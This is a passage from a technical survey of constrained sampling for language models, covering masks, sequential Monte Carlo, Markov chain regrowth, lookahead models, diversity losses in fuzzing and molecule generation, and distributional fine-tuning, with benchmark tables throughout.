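| First digit | After the second digit | Feasible mass | New weight | Chance of selection in each draw |
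|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

The program draws three times from this list. Suppose it picks 01 twice and 10 once. It gives each drawn particle the average weight, 2/3, so that the total stays the same. The share of particles that start with 1 has fallen from two in three to one in three, which is correct. The last digit must be 0 in every case, so the outputs are 010, 010 and 100. But resampling has also produced a duplicate and made 001 impossible. In longer texts, copies usually diverge because the program continues each one with its own random draws.

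Picking one of the three final particles at random gives 100 about 39% of the time, averaged over all possible runs. With ten particles, this falls to 35%.

To limit duplication, programs usually resample only when the weights have become very unequal. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses particles to increase a numerical reward, and after resampling it rewrites some of the text to restore diversity.

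In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Meta's LLaMA models. In one example, the model had to continue "The Fed says" without using a word of more than five letters. A mask allowed fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which had not yet broken the rule but had no natural ending within five letters. Sequential Monte Carlo produced ordinary sentences about debt, because the feasible mass after such a fragment is tiny and resampling soon removes particles that contain one.

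Lew and colleagues also tried beam search, which looks for the most probable text. With a large beam, it completed "The Fed says" with the single word "no". The model gave that ending a probability of about one in 125,000, but any particular longer continuation was even less likely. Their short paper included demonstrations and a programming library but no benchmark.

### How many particles, and for what gain

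João Loula, Benjamin LeBrun and colleagues ran a larger test in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. They point out that the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(g‖m), where m is the distribution that the mask produces. This divergence is large when outputs that are likely under g are rare under m.

KL(g‖m) can be small even when the mask's typical output is very wrong. For Park and colleagues' binary strings, KL(m‖g) is 17.5 bits, but KL(g‖m) is only 2 bits, because a quarter of masked samples are among the eight strings that g favours. Those eight have weights tens of millions of times larger than the rest. Ten masked samples will include at least one of them 94% of the time, and resampling by weight will then almost certainly select one. Rejection sampling would need about 115 draws for each valid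 string.

Loula and colleagues used ten particles on four tasks, in which models wrote data-science programs, database queries, drug-like molecules and formal goals for block-stacking problems. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs, except for molecules, which are scored on their resemblance to known drugs.

| | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
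| No rule | 6.3 | 0.13 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
| Mask | 8.6 | 0.19 | – | 55.9 |
| Mask with weights | 8.3 | 0.23 | – | 59.7 |
| Weights, resampling and extra checks | 41.9 | 0.58 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

The data-science task had no mask because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model already wrote grammatical Python.

Weights alone made little difference, and Loula and colleagues suggest that a mask's bias may be milder on such tasks than in ordinary prose. Most of the improvement came with the extra checks, which were too slow to run on every possible token. For database queries, the program checked that each column belonged to a table in the query. For planning goals, it simulated a known correct plan and compared the result with the part of the goal written so far. For data science, it ran the unfinished program on the supplied test case and looked for errors. The last two checks use information about the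 correct answer that an application may not have, so the gains on those tasks do not reflect faithful sampling alone.

Resampling saved computation on three of the tasks, where the full method did at least as well as weighting finished outputs while using a tenth as many particles. It also made the molecules more diverse, even though it copies particles. To check faithfulness, Loula and colleagues estimated the divergence from g on one representative problem per task. Leaving out the weight correction significantly increased the divergence on every task.

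*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) used the method to make small models practise particular grammar with learners of English. If the target is "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, a quick test favours particles that contain "enjoy", and a parser checks the grammar when the text is finished. The method raised the share of replies with the target grammar from 58% to 98% for a model with half a billion parameters. The best earlier result came from a model 140 times larger. McCurdy and colleagues always kept the particle with the highest weight, so the result measures accuracy, and repeated replies might vary less than samples from g.

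Weights are also useful when the output must come from a fixed list, such as a shop's products. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, by Ye, Jain and colleagues, introduces a form of importance sampling (correcting samples with weights) for such cases. Its bias disappears in the limit.

### Cutting and regrowing an output

Another approach starts from one complete output and keeps revising it. Emmanuel Anaya Gonzalez, Sairam Vaidya and colleagues developed it for language models with grammars in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*. The program draws an output x with a mask, cuts it at a random point, and regrows the rest with the mask to make a new output y. It then accepts y with probability

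min(1, p(y) · q(x | y) / (p(x) · q(y | x))),

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current output is x. If it refuses y, it keeps x. It repeats this a set number of times and returns the last output. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which the states of the chain are whole outputs instead of notes. The formula should compare g(y) with g(x), but both equal p divided by Z, so Z cancels and the program never has to know it.

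The simplest version always cuts before the first token and regenerates the whole string. Then q(y | x) is the masked probability of y, and the fraction reduces to the product of y's feasible masses divided by the product of x's. Among the three strings with exactly one 1, the product of feasible masses is 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for the other two. The sampler therefore always accepts a move from 100 to another string but rejects half of the proposed moves from another string to 100. The share of outputs equal to 100 falls from 50% with a mask alone to 37.5% after one step, 34.4% after two and 33.6% after three, approaching the correct one third.

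Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues proved that the output distribution never moves further from g as the number of steps grows, and that it converges to g if the cut can always fall before the first token. Every intermediate output is valid, so the program can stop at any time. However, the theorem does not establish how many steps are enough. It also applies to the distribution over many runs, so a step in a single run can still replace an output with a less probable one. If sampling with the mask rarely produces the outputs that are most probable under g, the program may spend a long time on others.

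On Park and colleagues' benchmark problems, they tested three ways of choosing where to cut the output. After ten steps, the estimated KL divergence was lower than with a mask by an average factor of 5.1 when the program regrew the whole output, 2.4 when it preferred to cut where the model was uncertain, and 2.1 when it cut at random. These estimates used 100 runs per method, so they are rough. Regrowing everything probably worked best because a late cut leaves the opening unchanged, and a mask can do the most harm there by not accounting for what comes later.

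Ten Markov chain steps with full regrowth take 11 masked generations per output. CARS, an exact sampler, needed about ten attempts per output on the hardest task in its table. But CARS becomes efficient by using a record of earlier attempts at the same prompt. The Markov chain starts afresh each time and suits applications with only one or a few outputs per prompt.

### A simpler model that can look ahead

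The backward pass is impractical for a neural network, but it works on a simpler model trained to imitate the network. The program can use the simpler model's estimates of future validity to guide the network. The simpler model is often a hidden Markov model. At each step, it moves to one of a fixed number of hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the previous state, and draws a token from the new state's distribution. The backward pass sums over pairs of a hidden state and a state of the rule's automaton, and there are few enough pairs to make this practical.

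Dang and colleagues trace the idea to GeLaTo, a 2023 system for including required keywords. In 2024, its successor, Ctrl-G, extended the idea to rules that can be checked by a deterministic automaton, which has a single next state for each symbol. Dang and colleagues' 2026 method also handles nondeterministic automata, which may have several next states for the same symbol and can be much smaller. For one SQL grammar, the nondeterministic automaton had about 8,000 states, compared with 57,000 for the deterministic one.

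Dang and colleagues add a limit on the number of tokens. Their first method works backward from the limit and records which automaton states can still reach a valid ending in the tokens that remain. This is a backward pass with yes-or-no values in place of probabilities, much like the arc consistency that Pachet and colleagues used to remove dead ends. Suppose the output so far is `{"x":`, the value must be an integer, and each symbol takes one token. With three tokens left, the program allows a digit, which leaves room for the closing brace and the end marker. It forbids a minus sign, because the remaining two tokens could not fit a digit, the brace and the end marker. The method makes every output valid within the limit and reduces speed by about 10%.

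The limit does nothing to correct the proportions. For the strings with exactly one 1, this mask still produces 100 half the time. Dang and colleagues' second method therefore brings in the hidden Markov model. The program draws the next token a after the text s with probability proportional to

p(a | s)ʷ · h(a | s, rule)¹⁻ʷ,

where h is the hidden Markov model's probability given that the finished text passes the rule, and w sets the balance between the two models. Sequential Monte Carlo can then correct some of the error.

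That correction matters because a poor estimate can be worse than none, as Pachet's variable-order example showed. Dang and colleagues' results on database queries show something similar. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right answer.

| Particles | Ordinary mask | Mask with token limit | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
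| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

With one particle, nothing corrects the estimates and the ordinary mask does best. With eight, the hidden Markov model scores two points higher than the ordinary mask but almost the same as the mask with a token limit. On 1,000 tool calls in JSON, the largest hidden Markov model and the ordinary mask scored 66.5% and 66.4% with one particle, and 71.6% and 69.7% with 16.

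Drawing two million samples from the language model beforehand took about two GPU hours, and training the hidden Markov model took up to three more. During generation, the method ran at a third to a tenth of the language model's normal speed, depending on the number of hidden states. An application might therefore do as well by using the same time to run more particles with the faster mask.

### Estimates from a parser or a constraint solver

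A grammar engine's parser state is already a compact summary of the text. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues used this state to estimate future validity without imitating the whole language model. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 outputs from the base model. At every token, they recorded the parser's state, any partly written symbol, the next token and whether the finished output was valid. They trained a small statistical model on these records to predict validity. During generation, their program, SHIM, multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction and rescales the results.

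They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for bit arithmetic. The figures are averages, with lower divergence meaning greater faithfulness to g.

| | KL divergence from g | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, after at most 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.6 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| SHIM using the next token only | 0.13 | 2.5 |

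Logistic regression, a weighted sum of the recorded features, beat the mask on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also faster, which Özgü and colleagues attribute to its shorter outputs. The comparison with ASAp is less informative because ASAp can need thousands of samples to converge.

Both full versions of SHIM did better than the mask on three of four database queries and worse on the fourth, which joined two tables. The version that was given only the next token did far worse than the mask on one query whose table had several similarly named columns. A parser's state records what the grammar allows next, but not everything in the text that affects how the model will continue. The training method also needs valid examples, and if only 0.4% of the base model's outputs pass the rule, 1,000 samples will contain about four.

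Constraint programming can supply estimates without training. Manibod, Saikali and Pesant (2025), in *Constrained Sequential Inference in Machine Learning Using Constraint Programming*, combined neural networks with a solver that estimates the fraction of a problem's solutions in which a variable takes a given value. In their example, the first of three numbers can be 0, 1 or 2, and the others can be 1, 2 or 3. All three must differ, the last two must add up to 5, and the first and third must add up to more than 2. The solutions are 0, 2, 3; 1, 2, 3; and 1, 3, 2. The first number is 1 in two of the three solutions, so that choice gets an estimate of 2/3. When generating text or music, their program GeAI-BLAnC combines such estimates with the network's probabilities for the next token.

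These estimates differ from future validity because they count every completion equally, however unlikely the network is to generate it. They would be exact for the strings with exactly one 1, because the model there is uniform, but real models are not uniform.

The counts can still prevent many dead ends. Manibod and colleagues required molecules of 40 tokens to have a molecular weight between 200 and 275. The network alone succeeded in 7% of 100 attempts. Removing only the tokens that the solver could prove impossible raised this to 18%, and adding the estimates raised it to 92%. However, each molecule then took 67 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the network alone. At an acceptance rate of 7%, rejection sampling would take about 17 seconds per valid molecule and would be exact. The solver would have an advantage only for rules that the network satisfies less often.

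One of their musical rules was of that kind. It required each of up to eight bars to contain a different number of notes, and fewer than 0.2% of the test melodies did so over all eight. GeAI-BLAnC satisfied the rule every time but tended to crowd the missing notes into the ends of bars. The share of bars ending with a newly struck note was 4% in the test melodies and between 27% and 43% in the generated ones, depending on how many bars the rule covered. Manibod and colleagues call this the procrastination problem. The solver counts many ways to add notes later, although the network is unlikely to choose them, so the program doesn't satisfy the rule until it has to. Gradually reducing the network's influence lowered the range to between 23% and 32%, but moved two of the three rhythm measures further from the test melodies.

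### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the network predicts a separate distribution for every position. The program fills in the whole text from these predictions, keeps some of the new tokens, blanks out the rest and repeats. An ordinary mask is not enough here, because tokens that are each acceptable alone can be invalid together. If the output must be a two-character number, both `1.` and `.1` are valid, but choosing the two positions independently can produce `..`.

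Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, found that an exact calculation is possible within each step because, once the network has made its predictions, a token's probability does not depend on the tokens around it. The program only has to track the automaton's state, so the backward pass works as it does for a Markov chain.

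Running the pass one position at a time more than doubled generation time. Dang and Ermon instead choose the automaton's state at the midpoint of the text first, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, making all the choices at each level in parallel. On 200 tool calls, this added 4% to generation time.

They tested the method on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one set of tool calls in JSON, random sampling from the smaller model, Dream, gave the correct call 22% of the time without the rule and 69% with it. Most of the gain came from making more calls valid. Without the rule, only 31% of calls followed the schema, but about 71% of those were correct. Those valid calls probably included a larger share of the easier requests.

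With a deterministic automaton, each step samples exactly from the network's independent predictions for that step, restricted to texts that pass the rule. But the finished text is not an exact sample from g, the diffusion model's overall distribution restricted to texts that pass. Dang and Ermon acknowledge that sampling from g is intractable. Like a mask, their method rescales probabilities at each step, so it does not make partial texts rarer when they leave the rule hard to satisfy. With a nondeterministic automaton, which they used for SQL, each step is also approximate, because the calculation counts a text once for every path by which the automaton accepts it.

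## What filters cost in diversity

Filtered outputs can be less varied than the base model's for three reasons. The rule forbids some outputs. The filtering method may make some permitted outputs too common and others too rare. The program may also use settings, such as a low temperature, that reduce variety with or without a rule. A more faithful sampler can correct the second problem but not the other two.

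### Three losses in a four-note melody

The four-note melody of Pachet and colleagues, which must end on D, is small enough that each loss of diversity can be measured exactly. The table's last column converts each entropy into the number of equally likely melodies that would have it.

| | Entropy in bits | Equally likely melodies |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain, no rule | 5.67 | 51 |
| Exact conditional distribution | 3.83 | 14.2 |
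| Mask that also removes dead ends | 3.81 | 14.0 |
| The same mask at temperature 0.5 | 3.20 | 9.2 |

The rule removes 44 of the 60 possible melodies and about 1.8 bits of entropy. The mask's distortion removes less than 0.02 bits more, or about 1% of the combined loss, so an exact sampler would recover almost none of the lost entropy here.

The last row shows the effect of temperature, a setting T that raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5 it squares the probabilities, which makes likely notes even more likely. In this example, that lowers the entropy by 0.61 bits, over 30 times as much as the mask's distortion does. A program that always chose the most probable allowed note would write CCCD every time, so its entropy would be zero.

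Top-p sampling, another common setting, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. A cap on retries also narrows the output, because difficult prompts fail more often. Loosening these settings does not reliably help. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) counts diversity as useful only when it widens the range of good outputs, and examines why temperature and truncation rules often fail to do so.

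*When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that an automaton mask consistently lowered the entropy of the next-token distribution in a system that recommends web services. Entropy measured one token at a time can't separate the rule's own effect from the distortion caused by the mask, because that distortion appears in the proportions of whole outputs, which this measure does not capture.

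### Rules that raise entropy

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to one output and 1% to each of ten others. Its entropy is 0.80 bits. If a rule forbids the most likely output, the probability of each of the other ten rises to 10%, and the entropy rises to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

We can work out in general when this happens. Let f be the base model restricted to outputs that fail the rule, and let h(Z) be the entropy of the pass-or-fail result itself. Then the base model's entropy H(p) splits into three parts:

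H(p) = h(Z) + Z · H(g) + (1 − Z) · H(f).

The rule raises entropy if H(g) is greater than H(p), which happens when

H(g) − H(f) > h(Z) / (1 − Z).

A rule raises entropy only if the permitted outputs have more entropy than the forbidden ones, by a margin that depends on the acceptance rate. In the example with one favourite, the margin is 0.52 bits and the difference is 3.32, so the rule raises entropy. In the melody example, the forbidden melodies have an entropy of 5.23 bits and the permitted ones 3.83, so the rule lowers entropy.

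A severe distortion can also leave entropy unchanged. For Park and colleagues' binary strings, an exact sampler chooses almost equally among eight strings, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. By the earlier calculation, the mask produces 00000 half the time, although the exact sampler would almost never produce it. The mask divides the other half equally among 16 strings, so its entropy is also 3 bits. It even looks more diverse than the exact sampler if we count the strings that appear regularly, because that number rises from eight to 17.

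### Test files for fuzzing

Software testing is a good practical measure of diversity because testers need many different valid files. A fuzzer looks for bugs by randomly altering a small set of files, called seeds, and running a program on the huge number of inputs that result. A parser would reject invalid seeds immediately, and similar seeds would mostly test the same code.

In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 100 seeds with each method. They tested the database engine SQLite and libxml2, a library that reads XML. The fuzzer AFL++ ran for an hour on each set of seeds, in five separate trials. The table gives branch coverage, the share of alternative paths in the program's code that the tests reached.

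| Source of the seeds | SQLite | libxml2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| ASAp | 29.9% | 11.1% |
| Markov chain sampler, ten steps | 33.7% | 12.8% |

Plain rejection sampling was impractical because only two of 500 unfiltered SQLite files satisfied the rule. Grammarinator, which generates random files from a grammar without a language model, produced the seeds with the lowest coverage. Coverage therefore depends on what the model has learned about realistic files as well as on variety.

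Greater faithfulness did not always bring more coverage. The table shows the version of the Markov chain that prefers to cut an output where the model was uncertain, which had the highest coverage of the three versions even though its samples were the furthest from g. The differences were small, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that this version explores more variants of the same file. The Markov chain used more computation per seed than the mask. The mask could have produced several times as many seeds in the same time, which might have narrowed the gap in coverage between them.

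Parys and colleagues added an exact sampler, CARS, to a similar test. They again used 100 seeds, one-hour runs and five trials, but counted lines of code instead of branches. They sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, so these settings did not narrow the output. The table shows results for prompts without the grammar. They used the JSON files to test a library called json-c.

| Files and model | Mask | Markov chain | CARS |
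|---|---|---|---|
| JSON: Llama 8B | 2,870 | 3,100 | 3,230 |
| JSON: Qwen 7B | 2,850 | 3,190 | 3,090 |
| JSON: Qwen 14B | 2,940 | 3,220 | 3,200 |
| SQL: Llama 8B | 20,726 | 21,041 | 22,456 |
| SQL: Qwen 7B | 20,016 | 21,435 | 21,278 |
| SQL: Qwen 14B | 20,142 | 21,631 | 22,827 |
| XML: Llama 8B | 7,117 | 7,964 | 7,984 |
| XML: Qwen 7B | 7,209 | 7,977 | 8,045 |
| XML: Qwen 14B | 7,249 | 8,011 | 8,041 |

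CARS reached 6% to 13% more lines than the mask in all nine comparisons. Every method obeyed the same grammar, so the grammar cannot explain the gap. The mask's distortion probably caused it. The approximate Markov chain closed more than half of the gap in eight of the nine comparisons and reached slightly more lines than CARS in three.

Small gaps in this table mean little, because two sets of 100 seeds from the same distribution can evidently differ by 110 lines. The simplified version of CARS that rules out only forbidden first tokens is also exact, so its seeds come from the same distribution as those from CARS. With JSON files and the Llama model, its seeds reached 3,120 lines, 110 fewer than those from CARS.

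A better prompt can sometimes reduce the distortion. When Parys and colleagues included the XML grammar in the prompt, the Llama model's masked seeds reached 7,844 lines, compared with 8,033 for CARS, a difference well within the margin of error. But with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap remained about 900 lines.

### Rare forms of valid output

A masked model can also produce only a narrow range of the outputs that the rule allows. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* measured this by drawing 1,000 email addresses and 1,000 web colour codes from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with masks from Outlines. The email addresses reached only 19% of the states in their rule's automaton, and the colour codes reached 17% of theirs. For example, no address had a quoted name before the @ sign, although the rule allows one.

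Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased these figures only to 23% and 32%. It also ruined the text under a rule that allowed ordinary prose. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another model, rose from 55 to over 55,000.

The study did not test unmasked samples, so it does not show how much of the narrowness came from the mask. The model would probably have written few quoted addresses even without the mask, and an exact sampler would keep them rare.

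The study's remedy departs from the model's probabilities by design. The program counts how often earlier outputs took each step between the automaton's states, and raises the scores of tokens that lead to rarely used steps. Within each output, it also reduces this bonus for tokens that return to the same state, because the model could otherwise get stuck writing endless decimals in a colour code.

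With steering, the email addresses covered 95% of the states and the colour codes 62%, and generation ran at about 88% of the original speed. When used as test inputs, the steered addresses raised branch coverage in an email-checking library from 46% to 59%, and the steered colour codes raised it in a colour library from 78% to 83%. Steering more than doubled perplexity on the prose rule, from 55 to 138, though this matters less for test files, where odd inputs are useful.

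### Molecules

Parys and colleagues found a much smaller effect on the diversity of molecules. They asked the models for new members of three chemical classes, showed them 11 to 32 examples, and aimed for 100 different molecules per method. They represented each molecule as a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 bits recording which small structures it contains. They measured diversity as the average distance between fingerprints, where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. The table gives the Llama model's averages over the three classes.

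| | Diversity | Chemically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection sampling | 0.83 | 85% |
| CARS | 0.85 | 87% |
| Mask | 0.82 | 70% |
| Adaptive weighted rejection sampling | 0.83 | 80% |
| Markov chain sampler, ten steps | 0.84 | 79% |

The differences in diversity are no larger than the variation between runs. The mask did more harm to validity, which the grammar only partly enforced. This measure of diversity would also miss some kinds of loss, because it leaves out exact repeats and doesn't track whether each molecule appears as often as it should.

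The choice of model affected diversity far more than the choice of sampler. For acrylates, compounds used to make plastics, the Llama model's diversity was between 0.74 and 0.81, depending on the sampler. The two Qwen models scored between 0.16 and 0.30 with every sampler, including the exact ones.

### Requests for a format and chat templates

Some research on "format" and diversity concerns the prompt, not the filter. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) used no mask. It compared full chat templates, which mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, with prompts that contained only the instruction.

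They tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks, including writing stories, answering questions and recommending books. For six of the tasks, they measured the average distance in meaning between ten answers to the same prompt. For the other three, they calculated the entropy of the topics, places or titles in 1,024 answers. The plain instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, for example, the average distance between the Llama model's answers doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

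Replacing the markers with the plain words "user" and "assistant" recovered only part of the variety. Asking the model to be creative did not fully compensate either. On the short-story task, it raised a smaller Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the plain instruction. Higher temperatures increased variety less when the prompt used a template.

Without the template, however, the answers were worse. Yun and colleagues drew up to 32 answers per question and used a reward model to pick the best. The templated prompts won more often for every number of answers they tried, despite producing less varied answers. Fine-tuning a model on plain instructions from the start gave still better answers and kept most of the variety.

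Asking for JSON can also change which answers a model gives. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 short tasks, such as "Name a tree", and asked for a one-word answer, either on its own or in JSON. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were among those of the other 43, and the average score fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58 with JSON. When the task was to pick a word, JSON raised the share of "serendipity" from 41% of answers to 64% and cut the number of different words from 52 to 36.

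This score measures agreement between models. Within a single model, the share of different answers among four replies fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. Some models switched to a new most common answer. Claude Fable 5, for example, never named cerulean as a colour in plain chat but always did in JSON.

The effect also depended on the format. XML narrowed the answers about as much as JSON. YAML and CSV, two other data formats, had no significant effect, and putting answers in square brackets made them more varied. Parikh suspects that training models to use tools is the main cause, because tool calls usually use JSON or XML.

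Parikh also measured the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. For the 36 models whose providers could enforce a schema, the average was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when the provider also enforced the schema. Nearly all the narrowing came from asking for JSON. The schema left the choice of word open, so the result does not apply to rules that restrict the content of an answer. Some providers may have enforced the schema without using a mask.

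A template or a request for JSON replaces the model's base distribution p with a narrower one before any filter acts, so even an exact sampler would sample from that narrower distribution.

### Variety the base model lacks

Exact sampling keeps the base model's relative probabilities, so outputs the model never produces still never appear, and rare ones stay rare relative to the other permitted outputs. This is why exact sampling left the Qwen models' acrylates so similar to each other.

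In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) measured how much variety models lose before anyone applies a rule. They used OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families whose training text is public. They took 20,000 short passages from that text, gave the model the first three to five tokens of each, and compared its next two to four tokens with the original ones.

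Each passage has only one original continuation, so the researchers could not calculate the variety of continuations for each opening separately. Instead, they measured the variety of opening-continuation pairs using a form of entropy that accounts for similarity, then subtracted the variety of the openings alone. The table expresses the result as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

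| | Training text | Direct sampling | Top-p sampling | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

Direct sampling, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, lost 8% to 12% of the variety in the training text. Top-p sampling removed another 3% to 4%, and always choosing the most probable token removed about a third in total. A filter applied to these models can only select from the variety that is left. The continuations were very short, so the figures may not hold for whole stories or programs.

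A different prompt can sometimes bring out answers that direct sampling misses. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) relies on a model's ability to follow instructions rather than on random token choices. With 256 answers per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, the method achieved 7.1 times the diversity of direct sampling on open-ended chat, on a score that accounts for quality. It also produced some kinds of answer that never appeared with the other methods. The model could evidently write them, but g would include too few of them to be useful, because g keeps the probabilities the model assigns to the original prompt.

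### Choosing a varied set

Even a sampler that draws exactly from g can return several near-copies, because it draws each output independently. For two-note melodies that must end on C, g gives CC a probability of 25% and GC 75%, so two draws will produce the same melody 62.5% of the time. A user who wants a choice would rather have one of each.

PoolDPP, which *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) introduced in November, selects outputs as a set. It first draws a pool of candidates from the model, then picks a fixed number of them using a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that makes similar items unlikely to appear together. For a set of two, the probability is proportional to

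k₁ · k₂ · (1 − s²),

where k₁ and k₂ are quality scores based on the model's probabilities, and s is the similarity of the two embeddings. If all the quality scores are equal, a pair with a similarity of 0.2 is about ten times as likely as a pair with a similarity of 0.95. Two identical outputs have a similarity of 1, so the method never selects both.

If PoolDPP were used to select two of the toy melodies, it would return CC and GC whenever the pool contained both. CC would then make up half of the outputs instead of a quarter. This is a distortion relative to g, but an intended one, because PoolDPP targets a distribution over sets that rewards both quality and difference. One version samples from an approximation to this target, with an error bound inversely proportional to the pool's size. The other greedily builds the highest-scoring set it can find, without such a guarantee.

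The team tested both versions mainly with Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. On arithmetic word problems, they chose ten solutions from each pool. Both versions of PoolDPP gave more varied solutions than ordinary sampling at its best temperature, but did not solve more problems. They produced at least one correct solution for 91.5% of problems, compared with 92.5% for ordinary sampling. When the greedy version put the most weight on diversity, 50% of individual solutions were correct, compared with 68% for ordinary sampling.

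Variety was more useful for ambiguous database questions. For example, "employees with managers in the NYC office" could mean that the managers work there or that the employees do. The team chose three queries per question from pools of 200. At the same level of precision, PoolDPP found more of the valid interpretations than a method that clusters the pool and takes the most probable query from each cluster.

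But no selection method can return an interpretation that is missing from the pool. On average, the pools contained at most 42% of the interpretations that human annotators had listed, and PoolDPP found just over half of those.

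## Filters compared with fine-tuning and reward steering, 2021 to 2026

A filter leaves the model unchanged but requires extra computation for every output. Fine-tuning does its computation in advance, adjusting the model's weights so that it follows the rule more often. A program can also fine-tune the model first and then discard the outputs that still break the rule.

| | Does every released output pass? | Proportions among valid outputs | Work per output | Work for a new rule |
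|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling from the base model | Yes | Exact | High if the model rarely follows the rule | Write a test |
| Mask | Yes, if the output is finished | Distorted | Low | Write a grammar or automaton |
| Trained model alone | No | Depends on the training objective | Lowest | Retrain, unless training covered similar rules |
| Trained model with rejection | Yes | Depends on the training objective | A few draws after successful training | Write a test and retrain |
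| Best of n samples | No | Exact for a yes-or-no rule | n draws | Write a test |

### Why training alone cannot guarantee a rule

The simplest way to train a model on a rule is to sample from the base model, discard the samples that break the rule and fine-tune on the rest. Kim and colleagues consider a rule that forbids the token "bad". Softmax turns every finite score into a positive probability, so the fine-tuned model can still generate that token. Reinforcement learning and training on human preferences also can't reduce the probability of a sequence to exactly zero.

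Even if a trained model has only a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule at each token, 39% of its 500-token outputs will break it somewhere. Fine-tuning on filtered texts is also an inefficient way to teach a model what to avoid, because those texts contain no examples of it.

### Training towards the exact conditional distribution

As Dymetman pointed out, a yes-or-no reward without a KL penalty does nothing to keep the valid outputs in proportion. Distributional policy gradients, a training method from 2019, aim at g directly. The program draws an output x from the current model q. If x fails the rule, it has no effect. If x passes, the program makes x more likely, with a strength proportional to

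g(x) / q(x) = p(x) / (Z · q(x)).

Repeating this reduces KL(g‖q). The program can leave Z out, because it changes every weight by the same factor.

Suppose a model has learned to end its two-note melodies on C, but writes CC and GC equally often, whereas g gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. A reward of 1 for each melody doesn't push the model towards either. The ratios above are 0.5 for CC and 1.5 for GC, so training with them pushes the model towards GC until its proportions match those of g.

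In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) applied the method to GPT-2. They drew samples from a saved copy of the model and replaced the copy whenever the newer version was closer to g, so valid samples became more common as training proceeded. They tested 17 rules separately. Nine required a particular word, such as "US", which appeared in 0.7% of the base model's texts, or "amusing", which appeared in 0.006%. Four required a word from a list, and four required a classifier to assign the text to a category such as "very positive".

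The comparison included three kinds of reward training. Plain reward training soon satisfied the rules but produced repetitive text, with many phrases like "high quality performance". A second version rewarded valid texts in proportion to their probability under the base model. Under this scheme, the highest average reward goes to a model that always writes the single most probable valid text, not to one that matches g. In the "very positive" test, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism.

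The third version added a KL penalty. On average it satisfied the rules slightly more often than the distributional method, but its texts were less varied and its training was less stable. In the "very positive" test, two sentences made up about 80% of its samples. The distributional method stayed closest to both g and GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall, but its average success rate was still below 100% when training stopped.

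The method can also enforce conditions that no filter on single outputs can express, such as a requirement that half of all biographies be about women. GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7% of the time, and the method raised this to about 36%. When Khalifa and colleagues also required every biography to be about a scientist, the share of scientists rose from 1% to 75%, and the same requirement for athletes raised their share from 18% to 93%. An application that needs every biography to pass would still have to discard those that fail.

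### A trained model followed by rejection

GUARD, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, does exactly that. It trains a model q towards g, then samples whole outputs from q until one passes. If q passes with probability A, the released outputs have the distribution r(x) = q(x)/A. Substituting q(x) = A · r(x) into the divergence gives

KL(g‖q) = KL(g‖r) − log A.

The first term on the right is the error in the released outputs, and the second measures the computation wasted on failures. Neither can be negative, so training that lowers KL(g‖q) lowers the upper bound on each.

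The acceptance rate alone says nothing about faithfulness. The table adds two invented models to the example of melodies that must end on C.

| | CC | GC | Invalid | Draws per valid melody | KL(g‖r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
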